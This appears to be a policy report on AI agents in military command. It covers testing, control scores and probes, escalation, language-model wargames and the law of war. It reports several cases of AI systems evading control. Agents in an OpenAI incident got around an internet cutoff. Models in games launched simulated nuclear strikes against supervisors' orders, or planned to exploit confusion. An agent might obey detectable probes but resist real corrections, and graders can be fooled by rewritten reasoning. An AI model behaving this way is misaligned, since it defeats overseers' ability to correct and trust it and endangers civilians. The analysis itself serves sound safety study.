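Suppose a tester wants to know how well the agent copes with jamming. With conventional software, the tester would jam the radar in half the trials, keep everything else the same and compare the errors on the map. But the agent reacts to jamming by turning to other sources, such as a patrol aircraft in one trial and an ally in the next. If the map gets worse, the tester can't tell whether the cause was the jamming or the ally's reports, which may have been an hour old. The agent also decides where the gaps are, so if testers score it on how many gaps it closes, it will look perfect even if it misses a ship in an area it never checked.

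Testers can deal with some of this. In an exercise they know every ship's true position, so they can check the map against that instead of against the agent's own list of gaps. They can also have the agent record which sources it used and when. Over many trials, this would show that large errors tend to occur when the agent uses the ally's reports, which is useful even though it doesn't prove that the reports caused them.

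Suppose an agent passes its tests and is deployed at sea. For three nights it tracks a fishing boat on the same course and stores the conclusion that the boat is harmless. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits both the radar tracks and that conclusion, with nothing to show which is an observation and which is a guess. The agent may also start checking the boat less often. It now behaves differently from when it was tested, but the usual rules don't require a new test because the software hasn't changed.

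The navy could freeze the agent's memory to keep the test results valid, but each watch would then start from a blank map, and continuity between watches was a main reason for having the agent. Labelling every entry as observed or inferred would be a better compromise. Each label has to be added when the agent stores the entry, though, and Richard and colleagues think few systems do this.

### One plan from three agents

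In another of their scenarios, a planning agent receives a campaign objective and passes parts of the work to three others. One works out supplies, one proposes strikes, and one decides what reconnaissance to collect. The planning agent combines their answers into courses of action, which it keeps revising as the situation changes.

Two staffs who give this planning system the same problem may get different plans, and may wait different lengths of time for them, even if neither makes a mistake. A small difference at the start, such as which supply route the agent considers first, affects everything that follows. To judge the system rather than a single plan, a tester has to run the same problem many times and see how widely the plans vary.

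The three specialist agents can also produce plans that conflict. For example, the supply agent might assume a brigade will be at the port until day three, while the strike agent's plan requires it 60 kilometres inland on day two and the reconnaissance agent has drones watching the road between the two locations from day four. Each plan is sound on its own assumptions, so a tester who examined the agents one at a time would pass all three, but the combined plan can't work. In an ordinary headquarters, the supply and operations officers would probably have noticed the conflict when they talked. The new system removes that conversation, which served as a check even though nobody had recorded it as one.

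An ordinary program could compare the dates and places in the three answers if the agents state them, but it couldn't catch an assumption that an agent left out. Catching those omissions requires testing all the agents together, and the work grows quickly because each added agent multiplies the combinations to test. The results can also be too noisy to use. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the claimed improvements for seven were smaller than the normal variation between runs. They also cite an experiment in which two models each complied with under 3% of an attacker's requests when used separately, but produced unsafe output 43% of the time when the attacker used them together.

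### Narrower claims, and what they cost

Nobody can currently support the claim that an agent is safe for command and control in general. Richard and colleagues think testers could support narrower claims once the testing methods mature, though many of these methods appear only in recent papers and have never been tried in a military headquarters. Using any of these methods also means giving up some of what makes agents attractive.

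One option is to limit the agent's mission. Developers of driverless cars state which roads, speeds and weather a car can handle, then test it within those conditions. A navy could similarly approve its agent only to advise, and only on mapping surface ships in one stretch of sea from six named sources. Testers can sample situations within those limits. But an enemy has a strong incentive to act outside them, and the agent must then hand the work back to staff. They would have to handle the unfamiliar cases, probably when they are busiest, even though the navy chose a language model over fixed rules to handle such cases.

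A separate program can also enforce certain limits by inspecting each action before it takes effect. A check on coordinates would have stopped the agent that sent a drone across the river. Such a program needs exact rules, so it can enforce "no drone east of this line" but not "avoid provoking the enemy". It will also block flights that an officer would have allowed, such as a search for a downed pilot, unless someone with authority to override it is within reach. The program also depends on accurate data. A ban on strikes against listed schools wouldn't have protected the school at Minab, which the targeting database recorded as a military site.

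In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also enforced limits on its agents by cutting them off from the internet, but they found a way around this. Testers should therefore test each limit against the agent it is meant to contain, and assume that the agent will try to get past it.

Testers can also measure how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs, but this takes more runs than people tend to expect. If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 20 clean trials, it might still fail 14% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% at that confidence takes about 300 clean trials, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

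Running an agent 300 times may be affordable in simulation. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Institute's network cost $168, so 300 would come to about $50,000. An exercise with real ships can't be repeated that often. Somebody also has to grade all those runs, and grading only the final answer would miss an agent that reached it by a forbidden route. Language models can do some of the grading, but they can be manipulated. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions alone, raised the graders' rate of wrongly passing it by up to 90%. A tight limit on variation also makes an agent less useful to a commander, because it rules out some of the unusual plans that make it worth asking for dozens of them.

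Finally, evidence can carry an expiry date, so that approval lapses after a set period, when a new agent joins the group, or when behaviour moves outside the range that testers measured. To detect such a change in behaviour, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a copy of the agent as it was when it passed. Technicians feed the copy some of the information that the working agent receives and compare the two. If the copy would have sent a drone to the border crossing and the working agent doesn't, someone should find out why. The working agent may have learned something valuable or picked up a dangerous habit, and the comparison alone won't show which. Either way, the army must retest an agent that its staff have come to rely on, or wipe its memory and lose what it has learned. Richard and colleagues also want a named person to be responsible for whatever uncertainty remains.

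### Detecting and restoring lost control

Sahoo's proposals start where testing leaves off, with an agent that is already on a mission. The central one is a Control Quality Score between 0 and 1, which a commander would see in real time. It combines six measures, one for each way of losing control:

- how closely the agent's reading of orders matches what operators meant
- how much its behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the change the operator wanted
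- how far its beliefs agree with the operator's
- how much of its "irreversibility budget" is left
- how recently it and the operator confirmed that they share the same picture
- what fraction of a group of agents still responds properly

The score is the lowest of the six results, so five good results can't make up for a bad one. The irreversibility budget limits how much irreversible action an agent can take in total. Each action counts for between 0, for reading a database, and 1, for authorising a weapon's release, and an agent that has used up its budget must stop and ask.

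Above 0.8, the agent operates normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, operators watch it more closely. Below 0.6 it may take only reversible actions, below 0.4 it can do little more than hold its position, and below 0.2 it goes into a preset safe state, such as flying home. Software outside the agent enforces these levels so the agent can't argue its way around them. Operators also send occasional probes, small harmless corrections such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, to check whether the agent still obeys.

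Sahoo works through an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing:

| Minute | Event | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | The enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones believe it | 0.64 | Closer watch |
| 28 | The commander tells them to ignore it, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time away | 0.58 | Reversible actions only |
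| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target | 0.71 | Closer watch |
| 45 | Operator and drones confirm a shared picture | 0.86 | Normal |

The reset at minute 33 is a "belief reset", which returns the disputed beliefs to neutral and has the agent rebuild them from sources the operator approves. If false data has spread too far, the operator can reset all of the agent's beliefs. For groups of drones, Sahoo proposes isolating those that no longer respond, regrouping the rest and then trying to recover the isolated ones.

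The score in Sahoo's scenario can't climb to 0.86 by minute 45, because the lowest measure at minute 33 is the irreversibility budget, at 0.71, and spending can only rise. Sahoo's rules allow the commander to add to the budget, but the scenario doesn't include this. The thresholds can also stop an agent from using its full budget. An agent with a budget of five weapon releases would drop to 0.4 after the third, and the rules would then freeze the other two. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating against real data. The larger idea, that control comes in degrees and can fall during a mission, doesn't depend on these numbers.

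Probes work only if agents can't tell them from real orders, because an agent that can spot probes may obey them all and still resist a real correction. Astra sometimes noticed that a reply was probably automated, and the Institute worried that Astra had recognised the simulation.

Belief resets carry a different risk, because they rely on a score that measures disagreement between the agent and the operator, and the operator may be the one who is wrong. For example, an agent over Minab might see a football pitch and conclude that the building is a school, while the officer relies on an out-of-date database entry. The score would fall, and a reset could replace what the agent had seen with that entry. Sahoo requires the agent to report the disagreement and show its evidence first, so an attentive officer could reconsider, but a busy one might just reset the agent.

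An enemy could also attack the score with false data that makes healthy agents look out of control, so that the safety rules ground them. Sahoo calls this denial of governance. Varying the thresholds and keeping them secret would make it harder. Jamming might have the same effect with less effort, because an agent that misses a scheduled check with its operator must restrict itself to reversible actions. A drone that loses its link on the way to a target would have to break off its attack. A commander who bought the drone to finish attacks under jamming would want to switch that rule off.

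## Escalation when agents advise or act in a crisis

A drone that finishes its attack without a radio link may hit its target ten minutes after the two governments agree to a ceasefire. The other side knows only that the attacks haven't stopped. Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, can therefore start with a machine that works as designed. Strategists distinguish three kinds of escalation by what the responsible side intended.

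In deliberate escalation, a government means to intensify a conflict and expects its opponent to notice. For example, a president might order a cyber agent to shut down an enemy port for a day as a warning of worse to come.

Escalation is inadvertent when a government deliberately takes an action but doesn't realise how its opponent will see it. For example, the naval agent sends sensors wherever its map of ships is weakest. In a crisis, the weakest area may be the waters where the other side hides its missile submarines. The agent sends three drones there to fill the gap, and the other side concludes that somebody is hunting its nuclear deterrent.

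Escalation is accidental if nobody on the responsible side wanted the action. For example, an agent ordered to disable one supply depot's computers might copy itself to a neighbouring network and cut the power to an early-warning radar.

Agents make it harder to distinguish inadvertent from accidental escalation. The navy approved the goal of a complete map, but no officer chose those waters, so it is unclear whether the navy meant to send the drones there. The opponent sees only drones near its submarines, or a radar without power, and has to guess why.

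### Four routes to a wider conflict

The belief that an enemy has agents can shorten the time leaders have to decide, even if nobody has used one yet. Suppose a government sees missile launchers leaving their garages across the border and needs six hours to learn whether this is an exercise, because the next satellite passes then. If it thinks the other side takes 24 hours to plan an attack, it can wait for the pictures. If it thinks agents have cut that to three hours, it has to choose before the pictures arrive, and it may put its own missiles on alert. The other side then faces the same problem. A country that advertises its fast planning to deter an enemy, as supporters of decision advantage propose, could therefore provoke this reaction. The effect is greatest for missiles and cyber attacks, which are ready to launch once somebody decides.

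Two sides' agents can also escalate a crisis by responding to each other. Suppose each side has an agent that schedules air patrols and sends 20% more aircraft than the other side last sent. Ten responses turn a patrol of four aircraft into one of about 25, and at five minutes per response this takes less than an hour. If each agent sent 20% fewer aircraft instead, the patrols would soon shrink to nothing. The response rule determines whether the patrols grow or shrink, while speed affects whether a person notices in time. Neither side would find the problem by testing its own agent alone, because it depends on how the opponent's agent responds.

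Rickli and Knappe cite stock-market flash crashes as an example of automated systems amplifying one another. In the largest, on 6 May 2010, stocks temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value. US regulators found that one fund's program for selling futures contracts set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. A five-second automatic pause on the futures exchange helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled some of the worst trades.

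The analogy is useful for how the loop started but not for how it ended, because no third party can pause two armed forces for five seconds and nobody can reverse a missile strike. But aircraft need fuel and crews, so people have more chances to interrupt a spiral of patrols than one of trades. Cyber agents that respond to each other within seconds would be closer to the stock-market case.

Cyber intrusions can cause escalation because the victim often can't tell what the intruder is there to do. Access that lets an agent read a power company's files may also let it switch off the power, so spying and preparing an attack look alike until the damage begins. Suppose technicians find an unknown agent on a computer that carries orders to a missile base. In peacetime, they might watch it for weeks to learn its purpose. In a crisis, their leaders may have to assume it is there to stop them from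 retaliating, and so move their missiles or strike before it acts.

The government that sent the agent may also not know what the agent is doing. An agent as silent as the one planned under ECHOTRIBBLE could reach such a computer without the agent's operators knowing. If the other government called to ask about it, even an honest official might be unable to answer.

Leaders who fear losing contact with their forces may grant authority in advance. They might allow a fleet's agents to strike any launcher that has fired on a ship, and the launchers around it, if the fleet has heard nothing from headquarters for ten minutes. Accidents could trigger a rule that seemed sensible when leaders approved it in calm conditions. Months later, a software fault might cut the link, and a nervous crew on the other side might fire one missile without orders. The agents could then destroy six launchers before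 anyone discovered either mistake.

Governments may also want to give AI agents such authority to make their threats more convincing. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. Having less control also makes such threats harder to call off.

Uncrewed weapons may raise or lower the risk of escalation. Rickli and Knappe warn that governments may use force more readily when machines absorb the losses. But governments may also find the loss of a machine easier to forgive. After Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people, which was disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

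### What models did in simulated crises

No armed force has published a record of how agents behaved in a real crisis, so most of the evidence comes from games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight invented nations. Each simulated day, the models chose from 27 actions, including trade agreements, messages, cyber attacks, invasions and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed statistically significant escalation early on. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but escalation was sometimes sudden and hard to predict. Most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

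Those models are long obsolete, but the concern applies to newer ones too. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

Payne, of King's College London, published a more elaborate game in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

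The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a score, which the models were not shown. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a single tactical nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, although the smallest was only a symbolic gesture. The mildest action the models chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they picked 45 times. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or higher. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Two of the actions above that level are threats rather than strikes, so the number of games with a nuclear explosion may be slightly lower than 20.

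Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced itself:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Gemini chose all-out war, but GPT-5.2 reached it only through accidents built into Payne's rules. Every nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew about the accident. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes, which it described as "controlled", in another. Accidents turned both into all-out war.

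Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's play. In games without one, its highest action in each game had a median value of 175, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost to every other model. With a deadline, the median rose to 900 and it won six of eight games. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects. Still, a tester who saw only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 restrained.

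Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. Payne could track what followed 268 nuclear-level moves, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them. In this game at least, a model that advised a leader to threaten nuclear use to end a crisis would usually have been wrong.

In August 2026, a team from CSIS and Scale AI tested models without an opponent or a score. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model played an adviser to a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force.

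The share of responses in which a model chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). ERNIE and GLM are both Chinese, so country of origin doesn't explain the difference between them. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31% of responses for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the responses for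 China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in nine of its 14 plays in Payne's games, but it almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. Repetition may account for some of the difference. A player in Payne's games made about 16 choices on average, and a 2% chance at each would add up to

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

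or 28% over a game. That is well short of nine in 14, so the design of the games probably explains much of the rest.

Neither study compared the models with people doing the same task. Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024, giving a fictional US-China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say only that models can be more aggressive and that the models' answers changed with the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, and the models are now several generations old, so the study can't show whether experts would have made the concessions that Payne's models refused.

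### What the games say about real advice

One objection is that wording can change the results. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about who controls Greenland, all eight models escalated more often when the prompts encouraged coercion, and much less often when the prompts emphasised norms. Escalation in that game included harsh language and economic pressure. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

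These findings undermine any claim that a particular model is hawkish or dovish, but they don't make the models safer to consult. If one staff officer describes a blockade as "a threat to the nation's survival" and another describes it as "a dispute over shipping", they may receive different advice. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2. Five of the eight models showed no significant change, so an armed force could reduce this problem by choosing its model carefully.

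A stronger objection to Payne's most striking result is that the games reward winning. In his game, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory, and a large enough lead ends the game in victory. A side that makes a concession while its opponent presses on therefore loses territory. The scoring also discounts threats to destroy cities until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon, so the first tactical strike makes later threats more valuable. An all-out attack leads to mutual destruction only if both sides launch in the same turn.

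The scenarios also discouraged compromise. In one, the leaders were told that backing down would make allies defect, and in another, that whoever struck first would probably survive. In a third, Claude explained that it had to press its advantage because it had been told the opportunity might not come again. It was following its briefing, as a player of a board game would. The absence of concessions in 21 matches is therefore weak evidence that models generally refuse to compromise.

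But real instructions can also reward winning. A commander may tell an agent to keep a strait open without stating limits, because any human officer would know that the strait isn't worth a nuclear war. Payne's results suggest that the commander should state them. The benchmark is a useful check on those results because its models had no territory to gain. They rarely recommended using nuclear weapons but threatened to use them fairly often, so Payne's scoring is less likely to explain the readiness to threaten than the readiness to strike.

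Models may also treat the exercise as fiction. Several of the nine models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* refused a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. In a real crisis, models may therefore refuse, or behave in a way that no game has revealed. This doubt also applied to the tests of GPT-6 Astra, and a realistic setting may not remove it.

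This uncertainty affects military users as well as researchers. Headquarters run exercises all the time, and a model that is bolder in games might mistake a real crisis for an exercise. Refusals offer little protection, because armed forces can ask their suppliers for models that don't refuse.

The last objection is that what a model does in a game may be irrelevant if people decide whether to use nuclear weapons. No government has said it would let a language model make that choice, and Payne writes that nobody proposes this. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep people in control of the decision.

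An agent's advice can shape a decision even when people make it. If an agent drafts twelve options for a president and none includes a concession, the president has to think of one alone, perhaps with ten minutes left. Claude's reported ranking of targets in the war on Iran may already have had this kind of influence.

Staffs can correct this fault fairly easily. When Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with a "none of the above" option, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and proposed something else. Across all topics, their proposals often combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A headquarters could require every list to include at least one way to back down and have an officer check that it would work. It is unknown whether a model's advice changes leaders' decisions. Researchers could test this by giving experienced officials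 the same crisis with different sets of machine-written options and comparing their choices.

### How agents might make a crisis safer

Leaders in crises have often acted on wrong or missing information, and agents could give them better information. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. If an agent cuts the time needed to assess an alarm from 15 minutes to five, a leader has ten more minutes to telephone the other capital or wait for another sensor. An agent could also search for harmless explanations for the alarm while the staff prepares in case the attack is real.

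This lowers the risk only if several conditions hold. As in network defence, the agent needs evidence that doesn't come from the sensor that raised the alarm. Its summary has to include how uncertain its assessment is. Leaders have to use the minutes it saves to think, rather than promise to respond ten minutes sooner. The other side also has to believe they will do this, or it may see the faster staff work as preparation for a first strike.

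On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more, and the warning computer rated the report as highly reliable. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

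Petrov thought that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar showed nothing, but it could not yet have detected missiles launched from the United States. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

An agent could have helped Petrov by working out within seconds, from the satellites' orbits and the position of the sun, that reflected sunlight might explain the warning. Petrov had no means of doing this himself. But somebody would have had to provide that data and ask the agent to look for such an explanation, and the system's designers had not adequately allowed for this one. Reading the radar faster would not have helped, because there was nothing yet to see and radar evidence would have required waiting.

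A different agent could have made the night more dangerous by simply passing on the computer's rating. Petrov's superiors would then have received a report of five missiles, rated as highly reliable, without the doubts of an officer who knew how new the system was. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but he mattered because he influenced what his superiors believed. Armed forces are now giving agents this kind of role.

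Neither Payne's game nor the benchmark offered models the choice that Petrov made. In Payne's first-strike scenario, each leader received a report that intelligence agencies had high confidence in an imminent attack, and Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn. The models could not investigate the report before acting, and the benchmark has no option to ask for more information either. A test closer to Petrov's situation would give officers and models a series of alarms, most of them false, let them wait or query another sensor, and count how often each recommends retaliation for an attack that isn't happening. It would also have to include real attacks, because an adviser that dismissed every alarm would get a perfect score on the false ones.

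One success doesn't show that people are reliable, either. A different duty officer might have trusted the computer. Payne points out that every past crisis between great powers ended without nuclear war, whether through good judgment or luck.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi addressed part of this danger in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The statement isn't a treaty, and its promise of human control covers only the final decision. A country could keep that promise and still have agents assess an alarm, write the options and recommend a launch. The promise also doesn't cover non-nuclear forces, and a crisis would probably begin with those.

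Outsiders would struggle to check even this narrow promise. Fujimoto and Benz contrast verifying limits on AI with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can similarly measure how much a president relies on software. Even an inspector who saw a person at the console could not tell whether that person had time to disagree.

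The United States and China went a little further after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China confirmed both but called the subject AI. The White House did not say when the channel would open or which incidents it would cover, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

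In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo says one likely trigger for using the planned US-China channel would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

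By November, the two sides had broadened their agenda but published few details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the countries also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen on 18–19 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that current relations allow.

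The channel fits accidents by companies better than military operations. The US government could disclose that an American company's agent had broken into a Chinese hospital without revealing a secret. But if an Army agent entered a Chinese missile base by mistake, the government could not explain this without admitting that the agent existed and had been attacking something nearby. It might also find out too late, as OpenAI did with the break-in at Hugging Face.

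Beijing would also have to believe the explanation. Players in Payne's game could publicly admit that an escalation had been an accident, but some models instead planned to use the confusion to appear more dangerous. A government that expects such tricks has reason to doubt a reassuring phone call. The caller would be more convincing with evidence the other side could check, such as the agent's code or the list of networks it had permission to enter. But an army that might need the same agent again would be reluctant to hand over either.

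## Law, responsibility and the limits set by governments and suppliers

Handing over an agent's code might convince another government that an attack was an accident, but it wouldn't settle whether the attack was lawful or who is responsible for it. The law of armed conflict has no special rules for AI agents, and people and states have duties under it whatever tools they use. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out those duties most fully. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its basic rules on attacks as binding custom.

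Four of these duties matter most for delegation. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A garage can become a lawful target when soldiers start repairing rocket launchers in it, and stop being one when they leave. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

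The duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. A state that adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must first review whether its use would be illegal.

### Who must know what before a strike

Imagine that an agent recommends bombing a garage where, according to its summary, crews service three rocket launchers. A family of six lives upstairs. Different people need different facts at different times:

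| When | Who must know | What they must know | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | The lawyers and testers who approve the system | Which targets it gets wrong, and how often | Legal review |
| 09:00, the agent recommends the strike | The analyst | How old the sightings are and what evidence points the other way | Distinction, verification |
| 10:00, the commander decides | The commander | That six people live upstairs, what the launchers are worth to the enemy, and whether a smaller bomb or a later hour would do | Proportionality, precautions |
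| 11:40, the aircraft approaches | Anyone who can stop the attack | That the launchers left at 11:15, or that a bus has stopped outside | Cancellation |

An agent can help with all four. At 10:00 it might estimate how many of the six people a given bomb would kill. But it can't look up whether destroying three launchers justifies that many deaths, because the law sets no fixed ratio between the two. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would conclude. At 11:15 an agent watching the drone video might see the launchers leave, but it won't alert anyone if its task ended with the recommendation. The headquarters has to keep it watching and connect it to a person who can recall the aircraft.

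The 09:00 entry raises the hardest legal question. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what investigators find later. Suppose the agent had video of ordinary customers collecting their cars all week and left it out of the summary. The commander could say that the video wasn't available because no person had seen it. A prosecutor could answer that the headquarters held the file and that opening it would have taken minutes.

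The prosecutor's reading fits better with the duty to do everything feasible, at least when the staff is handling one strike. When it is handling a thousand recommendations a day, nobody has those minutes. But the commander chose that pace, so the shortage of time is a weak excuse. The UN mission's finding against the United States over Minab concerned the same duty.

Software that only recommends targets may not receive a legal review, because lawyers disagree about whether it is a means or method of warfare. Reviews of weapons are also getting shorter. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth told the Department of War to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not need extensive review. The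 memo also forbids the services to repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. That is sensible for a jammer, but under such a rule, an agent whose memory changes its behaviour without a new software version could go years without another review.

### Measuring which targets models choose

A reviewer could at least test which targets a model proposes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models sold to the public, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, play nations in 90 simulated crises. The crises were set in three regions and unfolded over several turns. Drinkall counted how often the models chose civilian objects and dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and the military, as targets. He also recorded the average and highest simulated casualty value, a measure based on the figure that armed forces use to decide how many civilian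 casualties a strike may risk.

All three models chose civilian targets, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, with an average casualty value of 28.4, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 strikes, with a casualty value of 17.6. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones.

The count of civilian targets is close to a legal test, because deliberately attacking a civilian object is unlawful however useful the attack would be. The casualty value is less close, because proportionality depends on what a strike would achieve. An attack expected to kill 28 civilians might be lawful, and one expected to kill two might not. Drinkall compared the three models only with one another, not with officers, and newer models have since replaced them. He also says the results can't be used to predict how versions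 adapted for military use would behave.

The difference between the models matters more than any single rate. Llama 3.1 chose almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini 2.5, and Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. An armed force that could have run such a test but didn't would find it harder to call a later strike an unforeseeable error.

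### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly take the blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow argued that for a sufficiently autonomous machine there would be nobody to try:

1. A side fights justly only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes. Sparrow thinks that this is the least we owe to the people we kill.
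2. The designers aren't to blame if they warned that the machine might choose wrong targets. And the more it learns and decides for itself, the less they could have foreseen or controlled.
3. The commander isn't to blame either, because the order to deploy the machine didn't determine which target it chose.
4. The machine can't take the blame, because blame must allow for punishment and nothing done to a machine would punish it.
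5. There is no other candidate, so using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who makes choices an officer can't fully control but is too young to be fully responsible for them. Drinkall traces the term "responsibility gap", the usual name for this problem, to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias.

Sparrow's argument is about machines far more independent than a missile-defence gun. He accepts that when a weapon merely follows its settings, the officer who uses it takes on the risk that it will go astray, as with artillery. Whether AI agents do more than follow their settings is open to dispute, because they choose their own steps but people still set the goals and supply the tools.

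**Command responsibility.** Since the Second World War, courts have convicted commanders for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This doctrine is hard to apply to agents because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and an agent has no criminal intent. The moral idea behind it, that people can be to blame for harm they risked but did not choose, is easier to apply. Someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day is responsible if the sparks burn down a neighbour's barn. This is a good reply to premise 3, which assumes that commanders deserve blame only for particular choices they control. Sparrow could answer that this punishes commanders for bad luck, but a commander who thinks the risk is too high can choose not to deploy the agent.

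The gap may remain even when an agent only recommends. The commander personally orders the strike, so there is an identifiable decision-maker and the doctrine isn't needed, but there may still be nobody to convict. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and an officer who honestly and reasonably believed a false summary has made a mistake but usually hasn't committed a crime. The officer is at fault only if checking was feasible, which was also the question with the garage video.

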